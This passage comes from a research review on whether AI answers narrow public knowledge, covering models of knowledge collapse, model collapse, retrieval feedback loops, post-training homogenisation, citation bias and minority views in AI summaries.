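Peterson varied most of the model's assumptions, and the results depend heavily on the cut-off. When the AI option covers everything within two standard deviations, which leaves out about 5% of a normal curve, the effect is minimal. When it covers only what is within a quarter of a standard deviation, which leaves out 80%, the effect is large. The model works out what follows if AI answers omit rare knowledge, but doesn't establish that they do.

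The arrival of new generations also narrows public knowledge much further, and it makes little difference whether a generation lasts 3 rounds or 20. Without them, it loses at most the part outside the cut-off and then stays stable. The loss of knowledge between generations is a strong assumption, because libraries and archives outlive the people who stop using them. Peterson's other interpretation, in which generations stand for layers of AI text, is more plausible for AI. An example is somebody reading an AI summary of an AI-written article that drew on Wikipedia pages edited with AI.

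The learning rate has a smaller effect, but it can still help. If people quickly notice that full samples have become more valuable, they buy more of them, which can offset a large price difference. The thickness of the tails mattered only when AI samples were more than about 30% cheaper.

The model also assumes that the public cannot tell an AI sample from a full one, and Peterson did not vary this assumption. People who knew that a sample left out the tails could in principle correct for it statistically, although Peterson argues that no real-life method exists for recovering the missing knowledge. Even a rough warning that an answer omits other views might help, because readers would then know to look for them.

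As a small test of the cut-off, Peterson asked four language models from 2023 and 2024 what philosophers say human well-being depends on. Across five versions of the question, Aristotle came up 4,779 times and Ibn Sina, one of the most influential philosophers of the Islamic world, 83 times. When Peterson asked for up to twenty names from a particular region, the evenness of the answers rose from 0.55 to 0.86, on a scale where 1 means every philosopher or school comes up equally often. The models could evidently produce many rarer names but left them out unless prompted for them. The cut-off therefore depends on how people ask, and may be moving outward, since newer models made more varied claims than older ones in later tests.

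### A model in which people stop learning

In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) present a model in which public knowledge can shrink even when AI advice is excellent, because people put less effort into learning.

Good decisions in the model require two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge, such as how a disease works, is useful to everybody. Context-specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms, concerns a single case and is useless without general knowledge. People who work on a case learn about that case and also add a little to general knowledge. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug mainly wants a working program, but a published fix helps everyone who later encounters the bug. People gain almost nothing from helping others in this way, so they work only as hard as their own cases justify.

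Agentic AI, in this model, gives people advice tailored to their own situation. It supplies the context-specific knowledge directly, so people work less and add less to the general stock. The stock also goes out of date as the world changes. Let X be the precision of general knowledge, which is higher when shared estimates are closer to the truth. Let C be what people add in one period and S how much the world changes. Then

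next period's X = 1 / (S + 1/(X + C))

With S = 0.1, a general knowledge stock of 4 stays at 4 if people add 2.67 in every period. If they add half as much, the stock drops to about 3.5 after one period and eventually settles near 3. In the full model it would fall further, because people gain less from learning about their own case when there is less general knowledge to combine it with, so they would cut their effort again.

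This spiral can end in total collapse when the elasticity of effort, ε, is above a critical value of 4. The elasticity is the percentage by which effort falls when the reward for it falls by 1%. When the stock X is nearly gone, maintaining it takes effort proportional to X². The reward for effort is proportional to √X, so people choose an effort proportional to X^(ε/2). If ε is above 4, this effort shrinks faster than X², and the stock falls to zero.

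An elasticity of 4 is high, since halving the reward would cut effort to a sixteenth. Below that value, the stock always recovers to a positive level, but a more accurate AI lowers that level. Above it, a large stock can sustain itself while a small one disappears, and a sufficiently accurate AI makes collapse certain. In both cases, people's long-run welfare can rise at first as AI advice becomes more accurate, but eventually falls.

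This model does not imply that AI answers crowd out minority views, because general knowledge is a single quantity in it, with no majority or minority. Concentration is even beneficial in one respect. People in the model live in separate communities that share knowledge only internally, and merging these into fewer, larger ones always raises welfare, because everyone is learning about the same truth and loses nothing by thinking alike.

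The model implies that if fewer people write up unusual problems, AI search will have fewer fresh pages to retrieve. The effect would probably be greatest for rare problems, which may have only one or two write-ups.

### Objections to the model of lost effort

The most important published objection, made by Kallel and El Louadi (2026) in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, is that the whole result depends on the elasticity of effort, which Acemoglu and colleagues do not measure. Kallel and El Louadi expect it to vary widely. Doctors and lawyers face legal liability and have licences and reputations to protect, so they are unlikely to stop learning because a machine answers well. People may give up much more easily on work that nobody checks.

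Measuring the elasticity would be difficult. The number of questions on Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers, has fallen since ChatGPT appeared, but some of the same discussion may have moved to private chats. Another difficulty is that Kallel and El Louadi define the elasticity as how strongly effort responds to the accuracy of AI, whereas the critical value of 4 refers to how strongly effort responds to its reward. A study that used their definition would be informative, but it couldn't be compared directly with 4.

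Kallel and El Louadi also object that AI can produce general knowledge itself, citing AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Acemoglu and colleagues partly answer this in an extension of their model. When AI adds a fixed amount of general knowledge in each period, the stock of general knowledge never reaches zero, but it is still smaller when AI advice is more accurate. The extension does not cover the case in which a more accurate AI also discovers more, where the stock could grow even as people learn less.

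Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, criticises the model for assuming that generations are identical and don't overlap. Robbins argues that adding older people would change the model's central results about stability.

MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) describes a two-phase remedy, a temporary moratorium on agentic AI followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi object that no company has an incentive to make its own product worse. They prefer better ways of pooling human knowledge, which also help in the model.

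### Training on the output of earlier models

Human writing matters for another reason, which is that language models learn from it. As AI text spreads on the web, new models train partly on what older models wrote. Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that repeated training of this kind degrades models, a process known as model collapse. Rare content disappears before common content, as Le (2026) recounts in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*

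Part of the cause is chance omission, which can also drop a rare view from a single AI answer. Here the loss is permanent, because if a view is missing from all the text one generation produces, the next generation has nothing to learn it from.

Le tested this with a very simple model that predicts each word from the two before it. The original training text came from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* or Melville's *Moby-Dick*, and each later generation trained on text from the one before, with or without some fresh human text. A second test used OPT-125m, a small language model that had already learned from a much larger body of text. The table gives the share of rare words that survived in the training text:

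| Fresh human text in each generation | Darwin, 12 generations | Melville, 12 generations | OPT-125m, 10 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 18% | 59% |
| 10% | 49% | 47% | 69% |
| 30% | 75% | 73% | 81% |
| 50% | 86% | 87% | 89% |

Even 10% fresh text stopped the decline, although at a much lower level than before. Keeping all past training text prevented any loss. A calculation that treated the loss as pure chance predicted the simple model's results to within 3 percentage points, so a preference for common words is not needed to explain them. OPT-125m kept more rare words than chance alone would predict, probably because each generation started again from the original model, which still had the earlier knowledge.

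Selecting typical text made the loss much worse. When a filter kept only the samples that best matched a reference set of human text, 2% of the rare words from Darwin survived, compared with 20% when the filter kept a random half. A filter that favoured rare words saved 56%, but the model became worse at predicting human text. Developers who filter training data for quality could therefore lose rare content unintentionally if their filters favour typical text.

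Copying can also fail by going out of date. In Le's formula, the share of items that a line of models still holds correctly settles at

q = φ / (1 − (1 − φ) × σ × (1 − u))

where φ is the share that fresh text supplies by itself, σ is the share that survives copying, and u is the share that changes in the world in each generation. If φ is 15% and σ is 82%, q is about 49% in a world that never changes. If one item in ten changes in each generation, q falls to about 40%.

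Fresh text was always available in these experiments, but in reality people have to write it. In Le's theoretical analysis, people can ask the model instead of finding things out for themselves, so the supply of fresh text depends on how good the model is. This is close to Acemoglu and colleagues' mechanism, and it means that an adequate share of human text today does not guarantee one later.

### AI search that retrieves AI-written pages

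AI search could narrow without any new training if it retrieves pages that a model wrote earlier. Druck and Smith (2026) simulated this in *RAG Collapse*, using 1,019 questions and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means having a model answer from retrieved text. Most of the questions ask for comparisons of products, brands or people, the kind that marketers target when they try to get clients into AI answers. Both researchers work at Graphite Growth, a marketing company with its own prompt-tracking tool, so their employer has a commercial interest in the subject, but the raw data are public for others to check.

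Each simulation began with real pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited. A model answered the question ten times from these pages. It then expanded one or more of its answers into online articles, which joined or replaced the original pages, and answered again. The researchers counted a comparison question as collapsed when all ten answers named exactly the same items. For other questions, they required every pair of answers that they checked to be paraphrases of each other. Of 1,528 simulations, 79.6% ended in collapse. The results for 101 comparison questions with one OpenAI model were:

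| What happens to the pages in each round | Collapsed at the start | Collapsed at the end |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written articles replace all of them | 3% | 88% |
| An AI-written article replaces one of them | 3% | 88% |
| AI-written articles join a pool that the system searches | 2% | 77% |

After an AI-written page replaced just one of the original pages, 23% of the comparison questions had collapsed, compared with 29% when AI-written pages replaced all of them. The models cited their own articles more often than the articles' share of the pages would predict, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In the version with a search step, the system also retrieved those articles disproportionately often, possibly because they answered the exact question.

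Luck played a large part in which items survived. When the question was about the best streamers on the video platform Twitch, one name went from appearing in half of the first answers to appearing in every answer by the fifth round, while another that had come up frequently disappeared. Nine runs of the same question ended with different sets of names, much like the eight worlds in Salganik and colleagues' music market.

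The simulation is close to a worst case because no new human pages appeared and every AI-written article came from the same model's answer to the same question. AI text on the real web comes from many models and prompts. In Le's experiments, fresh human text stopped the loss, although those experiments tested training, not retrieval. However, AI text is already common among the pages that AI search uses. Using an automatic detector that can make mistakes, Druck and Smith classified 39% of the pages ChatGPT cited in January 2026, and 43% of those it cited in June, as at least partly AI-written.

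Their measure of collapse also captures variety across answers, not within each answer. If ten answers all list the same ten views, the question counts as collapsed, even though every reader sees all ten. The items most affected are those that used to appear only occasionally and now reach no one.

### Several models instead of one

If one model loses rare content through its own random errors, several different models might preserve more, because they would not all lose the same things. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested this with small language models and a fixed amount of Wikipedia text. They divided the text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of the same model, so each copy learned from a different part. In each of ten rounds, the models produced new text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided again for the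 next round of training. The researchers then measured how well the models predicted human-written Wikipedia text.

A single model did best at first, since it had learned from all the data. Its advantage lasted less than four rounds with one type of model and less than three with another. Over all ten rounds, four models did best on average. The group of 16 started poorly because each model had so little to learn from, but it improved over time. When Hodel and West used larger models, the single model deteriorated more, so the benefit of having several grew. Replacing 10% of the generated text with original human text in each round also helped, but less than having several models.

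These results concern how well models predict ordinary text, which is not a direct measure of whether rare facts or minority views survive. The models also started with different training data. Commercial models learn largely from the same web, so four of them may provide much less variety than four of Hodel and West's models.

Models can also become more alike by retrieving text from the same sources. Druck and Smith describe a 2025 simulation by Wang and colleagues in which several models retrieved text from a shared store, added to it, and grew more similar over time. This is consistent with Hodel and West, whose models could have become more similar to each other while staying closer to human text than a single model would. But it suggests that having several chatbots to choose from would protect variety less if they all search the same pages.

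## Tests of what language models say on open questions

Peterson's model of knowledge collapse assumes that AI answers leave out rare knowledge. To test this, researchers ask many models open questions and compare the variety of the answers with that of web pages, human writing, the same model before post-training, or random choice. A model that looks varied by one comparison can look narrow by another.

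### Counting distinct claims

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured epistemic diversity, the variety of claims about the world in a set of texts. They tested 27 models, dating from November 2022 to August 2025, on 155 topics. Some topics were general, such as free speech and plastic waste, but most were people and events from 12 countries, such as Nelson Mandela and the Berlin Wall. Every model answered the same 200 requests about each topic, such as a request for an essay, both from its training alone and with retrieved web pages, for a total of 1.7 million responses.

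A language model then split the responses into 70 million short statements, and the researchers grouped two statements together if each implied the other. "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989" and "The Berlin Wall came down in 1989" belong together, but "The Berlin Wall fell" is a separate claim because it doesn't imply the date. In a check, an AI judge placed about 14% of the ungrouped statements in an existing group, so the counts of distinct claims are somewhat too high for both models and web pages.

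To turn the groups into one number, the researchers used Hill-Shannon diversity, which ecologists use to compare how varied the species in different places are:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of all statements that make claim i. Suppose that 70% of the statements about weeds in a lawn recommend herbicide, 20% recommend hand-weeding, 5% recommend clover and 5% recommend doing nothing. The sum is then about 0.87, and e^0.87 is about 2.4. The texts contain four claims but are only as varied as texts with 2.4 equally common ones. If the two rare recommendations disappeared, D would fall to 1.7, and if all four were equally common, it would be 4. Like the Gini index, D does not depend on which claim leads.

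A sample misses more of the rare claims when its source is more varied, so Wright and colleagues estimated each sample's coverage, which is roughly the chance that the next statement repeats a claim already in the sample. If 200 of 1,000 statements make a claim that appears only once, coverage is about 80%. They then cut the models' samples for each topic down to the lowest coverage that any model reached.

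### Rising variety and the gap to web search

Variety rose over the three years in three of the four model families, but not in Alibaba's Qwen. GPT-5 produced more than five times as many effective claims as GPT-4o. The first 40 Google results for the same topics averaged 3,110 effective claims, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5. Wright and colleagues conclude that search is at least 18.7% more varied than the best model they tested. They call this a lower bound because the web pages had much lower coverage than the models, so a larger sample of pages would have added many new claims.

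GPT-5 was released in August 2025. Its improvement over GPT-4o was many times larger than the 18.7% gap that remained to this baseline, so later models may already have passed the baseline if they improved by a similar amount.

The comparison is also between what one group of readers would find in all 40 pages and what another would find by putting 200 different requests to a model. Hardly anybody reads that many pages or makes that many requests, so the gap does not show how many claims any one reader sees.

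Retrieval raised the average number of effective claims from about 940, when models answered from training alone, to about 1,600. The gain was larger for topics on which the retrieved pages were more varied (a correlation of 0.73 across countries). Topics about the United States gained more than most, probably because the researchers searched from there. Retrieval can therefore widen answers only as far as the retrieved pages are varied, and Wright and colleagues warn that the benefit could vanish if AI-written text takes over those pages.

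Larger models made less varied claims than smaller ones. Compared with medium-sized models, small ones produced about 220 more effective claims and large ones about 190 fewer. Smith and colleagues found that larger models recall more references on thinly covered topics. Both findings can be true, because a model can store more and still repeat the same well-learned statements when the request is general. Peterson's test with philosophers fits this explanation, since the models produced many rarer names once the question mentioned a region.

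Wright and colleagues also compared the claims that models made without retrieval to Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language for eight countries. The English articles accounted for significantly more of the variety in those claims for five countries, and the local-language articles did so for none. A view that is common in Korea may be rare in English text, so an English-language answer can present a majority view in Korea as a minority one. However, all the requests were in English, and people who ask in Korean may get answers closer to the Korean account.

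The study provides little evidence about obscure subjects because it covered only topics with a reasonably developed English Wikipedia article. This excluded the topics that models probably know least about.

### What post-training removes

Wright and colleagues' search baseline does not show at which stage of a model's development variety is lost. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, looked for the cause by comparing models at different stages of training. They use "generative monoculture" to mean output that varies less than the human text available for the same task. They took 742 books with ten human reviews each from Goodreads, asked models to review each book up to ten times, and scored each review as positive or negative. The table shows the share of books whose average score was above 0.95, where 1 means that every review was positive.

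| Who wrote the reviews | Books with almost only positive reviews |
|---|---|
| Goodreads users | 2.8% |
| Llama-2 before post-training | 5.9% |
| Vicuna (Llama-2 trained further on example answers) | 44.7% |
| Llama-2-chat (Llama-2 trained further on human ratings) | 82.1% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 100% |

Before post-training, Llama-2 was nearly as critical as human reviewers, so the data it learned from cannot explain why it later became less critical. Training on human ratings had the largest effect, probably because people tend to rate friendly text highly. A reader who asks one of these models about a controversial book would not learn that many people disliked it.

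Reward models, the programs that score answers during post-training, may also be part of the explanation. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 31,250 human judgements of answers to open-ended requests, with 25 people judging each example. Reward models matched people's average ratings less well when people disagreed or when they liked the answers about equally. If a reward model prefers one of two answers that people like equally, training will push the language model towards that answer and away from the other.

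Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, examined which ideas become more common and which become less common. They asked 29 models for one sentence on the best way to deal with climate change, using 64 wordings of the request, and collected 50 answers per wording from each model. Twenty-four of the models came from eight open families, each with a base version (before post-training), a post-trained version of similar size and a larger post-trained one. The other five were four small commercial models and ClimateGPT, which developers had trained further for climate questions. Another model extracted key terms from the answers, and the researchers sorted these into 48 topics with about 89% accuracy.

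Renewable energy gained the most after post-training, while political and social change, alternative economic systems and nuclear energy declined. The researchers then repeated the comparison for poverty and homelessness, using the eight base models and their large post-trained versions. The variety of key terms, measured by average distance, fell again, from 0.71 to 0.59.

Peter and colleagues report the effects as log-odds ratios, adjusted for differences between model families and wordings. The odds of a mention are the chance that an answer mentions an idea divided by the chance that it doesn't. The last column below shows what each ratio would mean for an idea that the base model mentions in 20% of its answers.

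| Idea | Log-odds ratio | Odds multiplied by | New rate, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewable energy (climate, large models) | 3.8 | 45 | 92% |
| Universal basic income (poverty) | 3.3 | 27 | 87% |
| Job retraining (poverty) | 2.4 | 11 | 73% |
| Nuclear energy (climate) | −2.0 | 0.14 | 3% |
| Landlord reform (poverty) | −3.1 | 0.045 | 1% |
| Pension reform (poverty) | −3.3 | 0.037 | 1% |

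Peter and colleagues describe renewable energy as almost 50 times more likely to appear, but that figure is a ratio of odds. An idea that starts with a 20% chance of appearing can become at most five times as likely. The changes are still very large, and an idea with a 3% chance of appearing will be missing from nearly every answer a user reads.

The researchers conclude that the climate answers favour technical fixes over political change. The poverty results fit that pattern less well, because universal basic income is a far-reaching economic reform and it gained more than retraining did. Basic income is also one of the key terms for the alternative economic systems that lost ground in the climate answers. Post-training may instead favour the best-known reply to each question, which would be bad for minority views of every kind.

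The wording of the requests probably exaggerates the effect. All of them asked for a "concrete" measure, which favours building solar farms over reforming institutions, and post-trained models follow instructions more closely than base models. One model proposed a reinforced concrete structure that could withstand climate change. The base models also received a slightly different prompt, a sentence to complete instead of an instruction. Asking for the single best solution also encourages a model to leave out other solutions.

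### What restored some of the variety

The commercial models mostly followed the same pattern, but they mentioned carbon pricing and nuclear energy much more often than the earlier post-trained models did. Narrowing therefore does not always favour the same ideas, and a developer's choices can make an idea common again while others stay rare.

Peter and colleagues also had the four commercial models brainstorm before answering. Each model listed 15 ideas, revised them to be bolder and more distinct, and then answered the original question in one sentence. This made renewable energy and energy efficiency less dominant, but mentions of political change and alternative economic systems stayed close to zero, and mentions of clean transport fell. The researchers analysed only the final sentence, whereas someone using a chatbot this way would also see the 15 ideas and could benefit more than the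 results suggest.

ClimateGPT retained the most varied key terms and stayed closest to the base models, although it too neglected alternative economic systems. Peter and colleagues take this as support for using many specialised models instead of a few general ones. One specialised model is weak evidence, since ClimateGPT also differs from the other models in age and original training.

Wu and colleagues had tried simpler remedies. When they asked Llama-2-chat to write as a particular person, the share of books with almost only positive reviews fell from 82.1% to 58.1%, still far above the 2.8% for human reviews. They also made the model's word choice more random, but at the highest setting only about half of the reviews were coherent enough to use.

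### How alike different models are

Consulting several chatbots would offer little protection against a narrow range of views if they all gave much the same answers. Jiang and colleagues tested how similar the answers are by collecting 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests from real chat logs. They turned the responses into embeddings and measured similarity on a scale where 1 means identical. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its responses had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. Jiang and colleagues call this pattern an "Artificial Hivemind".

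These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar answers that express different ideas would be. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed responses that Jiang and colleagues had shared. Responses to unrelated requests had a similarity of about 0.11, but responses that expressed different ideas in reply to the same request scored 0.70 to 0.72. For example, a metaphor comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief have similar embeddings because both are short, poetic and about time.

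Some convergence remains after this correction. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of all pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. That test used a word-sampling method meant to increase variety.

Embeddings can also miss a disagreement. Wright and colleagues found a similarity of 0.94 between the statement that Claude Shannon is the father of information theory and the statement that he is not. When they applied Jiang and colleagues' method to their own responses, most of the increase in variety over time disappeared, as did the effects of retrieval and model size. This is probably why Jiang's team reports persistent sameness and Wright's reports rising variety. Counting claims is the better method for minority viewpoints because it counts a view and its denial as two claims.

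The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* concerns metaphors for time, which seemed to form two groups, one about a river and one about a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each response compared time to. The river appeared in 90% of the shared responses and the weaver in only 3%, so there was one dominant idea and many rare ones. In 750 new responses from 15 more recent models, the river's share was 80.5%.

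The formula Wright and colleagues used gives 6.2 effective metaphors for those 750 responses and 1.9 for the 617 that settled on a single metaphor. Of the 37 metaphors, 26 appeared only in responses that offered several to choose from, and most of those responses came from five of the models. Asking for a list may therefore bring out ideas that asking for one answer almost never does.

Schaeffer and colleagues also tried five rewordings, such as asking for something original or telling the model to avoid the metaphor most models would choose. With the most effective rewordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable responses fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. Rewording seems to spread answers more evenly over ideas the model already offers, without clearly adding new ones.

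### References to scientific papers

Scientific references allow a more direct test of popularity bias, because databases record how often other papers cite each work. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for references in four fields and checked 69,557 of them against three databases. Most of the references that existed were to widely cited papers, with a median of 359 to 1,133 citations depending on the model. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) describes earlier experiments by Algaba and colleagues in which models also favoured widely cited papers, as well as prestigious venues.

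Naser asked for "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational" work, so high citation counts were partly what the user wanted. Errors also inflate the figures. Famous papers are easier to recall correctly, and if a model misremembers the title of an obscure one, the reference counts as fabricated and is left out of the median.

In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems by giving the models papers to choose from. They collected 120 real papers on one machine-learning technique, replaced the authors' names, changed the years, and hid the journals and citation counts. In each of 120 prompts, they listed a random 30 of the papers and asked for a short text citing at most ten. With random choice, the most-cited tenth of the papers would receive 15.6% of the citations. Across eleven models from three companies, the actual share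 ranged from 23.3% to 30.2%.

The models largely shared the same favourites, even across companies, and the best mixture of models still kept 55% of the excess concentration. Eight human experts showed almost no excess concentration on 53 of the same prompts. Their most-chosen tenth received 18.9% of the choices, compared with 18.7% expected by chance. But one expert did most of the work, so the comparison may reflect that person more than experts in general.

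The experiment does not establish that models favour already famous papers. They may have recognised titles from their training, or they may tend to favour the same kind of abstract. Either way, asking a second chatbot is unlikely to turn up a paper that the first one left out.

The limit of ten citations was essential because, in trial runs without it, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and were no more selective than chance. An AI answer that links to only a few pages has a similar limit, but finding out which sites AI search cites requires audits of real products.

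### Fewer claims and fewer errors

A narrower answer may be more accurate. Wu and colleagues found that models writing code used fewer different algorithms than human programmers, but their solutions were correct more than twice as often as the average human solution and ran faster. Naser's results suggest the same for references. GPT-5 mini cited very famous papers and invented 11% of its references, while Claude Haiku 4.5 cited less famous papers and invented 57%.

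Hill-Shannon diversity does not distinguish neglected truths from mistakes. Suppose a model makes four true claims equally often, so D is 4. Another model makes the same four claims 90% of the time, still in equal shares, and makes ten different false statements 1% of the time each. Its D is about 6.1, and all of the increase comes from errors. Wright and colleagues did not measure factual accuracy, so errors could account for some of the extra variety in small models and some of the variety in web pages. A fairer comparison would count only distinct true claims, which is possible for dates and names but not for most opinions.

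The objection is much weaker where there is nothing false to remove. Alemohammad and colleagues offered the models only real papers, and the models still narrowed their choices. A negative review of a disliked book or a proposal to change landlord law is not an error either.

### What each baseline can show

Search results are a good baseline for what people lose when an AI answer replaces a search, but they represent the full range of views poorly because Google's rankings already favour popular pages, many of which repeat one another. A model that matched this baseline would give answers only as varied as the first 40 results. The gap between AI answers and search results has several possible causes, including training data, post-training and the length of the answers.

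A base model is a good baseline for measuring what post-training does, because the two versions learned from the same text. But few people would consult a base model instead of a chatbot, and a base model has already lost some of the rare content in its training data, so Peter and colleagues expect their figures to understate the total loss. How often an idea appears in a base model's answers also does not show whether the idea is sound or how many people hold it. A drop from 20% to 3% could mean that post-training nearly removed a sound minority proposal, or that it corrected for an idea that web text repeats too often. Outsiders cannot make this comparison for the commercial models because they have no access to the base versions.

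Answers from people would be the most informative baseline for judging how alike the models' answers are. People have long compared time to a river, and perhaps 80% of people would do so too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out by paying people online to respond to three of the prompts, but they suspected that AI had written most of the submissions and discarded the results. Reviews written before chatbots, such as those on Goodreads, avoid this problem, but only for questions that many people had already answered in writing.

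## Tests of summaries against known sets of opinions

Comparisons with web pages or base models do not account for how many people hold each view. Researchers can avoid this problem by collecting the opinions themselves, giving them all to a language model and checking whose views appear in the summary. These tests skip retrieval, so the model must have dropped any missing view while writing.

### 3,000 opinions and a trained judge

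*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) introduces DeliberationBank, a collection of 3,000 written opinions on ten questions, with 300 people in the United States answering each. Five questions had two sides, such as whether the Trump administration's tariffs would help or harm the country. The other five were open, such as how AI had changed the writer's life. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, wrote 750 summaries from samples of these opinions.

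A separate group of 4,500 people judged the summaries. Each person first wrote an opinion on the question, then rated one summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria and compared it with another summary. The criteria were representativeness (how well the summary captured the rater's own opinion), informativeness, neutrality and whether the rater would approve of policymakers using the summary.

Off-the-shelf language models reproduced these judgements poorly, with correlations of at most 0.4. The researchers therefore trained a small model on 3,600 of the judgements and tested it on the remaining 900. Its representativeness scores correlated moderately with people's ratings, at about 0.5. Only one person rated each pairing of opinion and summary, so the highest achievable correlation is unknown. On two new questions, the correlation fell to 0.2.

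The trained judge then scored summaries by 18 models, comparing each summary with every opinion the model had received. The average across the four criteria ranged from 0.550 for the smallest model to 0.622 for GPT-5 mini, on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores rose as the models received more opinions, up to about 100, and then levelled off.

### Two kinds of minority

The researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of the questions about tariffs and AI in people's lives. They counted participants as a minority if they said their opinion differed from that of most people in the United States. With all 1,000 opinions as input, every model's summaries represented this minority less well than everyone else. The gap in representativeness was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI.

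People can be wrong about how unusual their views are, so the researchers also used the text of the opinions to find unusual ones. They turned each opinion into an embedding and picked the 10% that were most isolated compared with their neighbours. They did this separately for people who expected good, bad or neutral effects from tariffs, and within each of eight topics on AI. The unusual opinions scored lower than the rest, by 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. When the researchers repeated the analysis on all ten questions, with 300 opinions each, the average gap was 0.036, and every model's gap was between 0.031 and 0.040. Randomly chosen groups of the same size scored only 0.001 to 0.002 lower than the rest, so group size doesn't explain the result.

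The two methods picked out almost entirely different people. Of the people picked by either method on tariffs, only 9% were picked by both. By a rough calculation from the study's figures, that is 18 people, compared with about 12 expected by chance. One participant who reported a minority view was unsure what the tariffs would do and wanted more data, which is close to what many others wrote. Another valued AI as a place to talk about post-traumatic stress without judgement, and felt alone. The text analysis picked out someone who welcomed tariffs for restarting conversations about race, and someone who used AI for help with brewing kombucha.

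Self-reports identify people who feel outnumbered, and the text analysis identifies unusual reasoning, including unusual reasons for popular positions, so neither method directly identifies minority viewpoints. The researchers recorded which side each participant took on tariffs but did not report gaps between the larger and smaller sides.

### How large the gaps are

A gap of 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 looks tiny, but the ratings occupy only half of that scale. To combine ratings with comparisons, the researchers converted a rating of 1 to 0.25 and a rating of 5 to 0.75. One step in the original ratings is therefore worth 0.125:

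| Group | Gap in representativeness | Steps on the scale from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-described minorities, tariffs (largest gap) | 0.08 | 0.64 |
| Unusual opinions, average of ten questions | 0.036 | 0.29 |
| Self-described minorities, AI | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Random groups | 0.001 to 0.002 | 0.01 to 0.02 |

The largest gap is similar to the difference in overall score between the best and worst of the 18 models, which is 0.072. Most of the other gaps are modest, but an average can hide a few large losses. If 29% of the unusual opinions lost a full step and the others lost nothing, the average gap would also be 0.036.

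The judge may give low scores to oddly worded opinions even when the summary covers them, which would exaggerate the gaps. It may also miss some omissions, which would make the gaps look smaller than they are. The low correlation on new questions is less of a concern for the comparison between minority and majority, which uses topics the researchers had trained the judge on.

Some gap is desirable because a summary of 1,000 opinions shouldn't give kombucha as much space as work or education. The prompt asked for an overall summary without mentioning minority views, so the results describe what models do by default. The study also has no summaries written by people, who might leave out just as much.

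### Speakers missing from parliamentary summaries

Whether a summary includes a view can also depend on things unrelated to how many people share it. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, with 1,242 speeches, and examined how accurately the summaries reported each speaker.

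Common measures of summary quality miss some of the worst errors. In a toy example from Cunningham and colleagues, John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul calls that a waste of money, and Ringo prefers pastries. If a summary swaps John's and Paul's positions, a standard similarity score for the whole text falls only from 0.79 to 0.72. The researchers instead had another model reconstruct each speaker's position from the summary alone, and compared the reconstruction with the original speech. With this method, the swap lowers the score from 0.77 to 0.50. It is still imperfect, because a correct summary in different words scores only 0.56.

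When the models summarised a debate in one step, four of the five were least accurate about people who spoke in the middle. The two Claude models favoured early speakers, while two smaller models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, favoured late speakers and left out many middle ones. GPT-5 covered speakers much more evenly.

The researchers then divided the task into stages. The model first summarised each speech under fixed headings, such as issue, position, argument and proposal. It next summarised all the positions together, all the arguments together, and so on, and finally combined these texts into one. The table shows the accuracy that the study's regression coefficients imply for the first, middle and last speaker:

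| Model | One step (first, middle, last) | In stages (first, middle, last) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50, 0.42, 0.40 | 0.44, 0.47, 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46, 0.17, 0.22 | 0.38, 0.26, 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35, 0.18, 0.20 | 0.26, 0.21, 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14, 0.08, 0.19 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09, 0.06, 0.11 | 0.10, 0.09, 0.09 |

Speakers in the middle gained with every model, but part of the improvement in fairness came from treating early speakers worse. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the first speaker lost nearly three times as much as the middle speaker gained. The thematic stage was also essential. When the models instead summarised each speech and combined the results directly, Phi-4's accuracy rose from 0.19 to 0.55 for the last speaker but stayed at 0.08 for the middle speaker. Telling the models to give equal attention to all speakers did not make the summaries more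 even, and it made GPT-5's less accurate.

Two other biases remained after the staged method. Speakers of languages with less text online received less accurate coverage, even when the models worked from the parliament's official English translations, although this effect was smaller than that of speaking order. The translations may have lost some of the meaning, and the tool that compared texts across languages may have been less reliable for these languages. The Claude models also covered speakers from left-of-centre parties more fully than others, and Phi-4 showed the same pattern once the staged method included enough speakers for a comparison. This was mainly because the summaries left out points made by speakers from other parties, rather than because they attributed false points to them.

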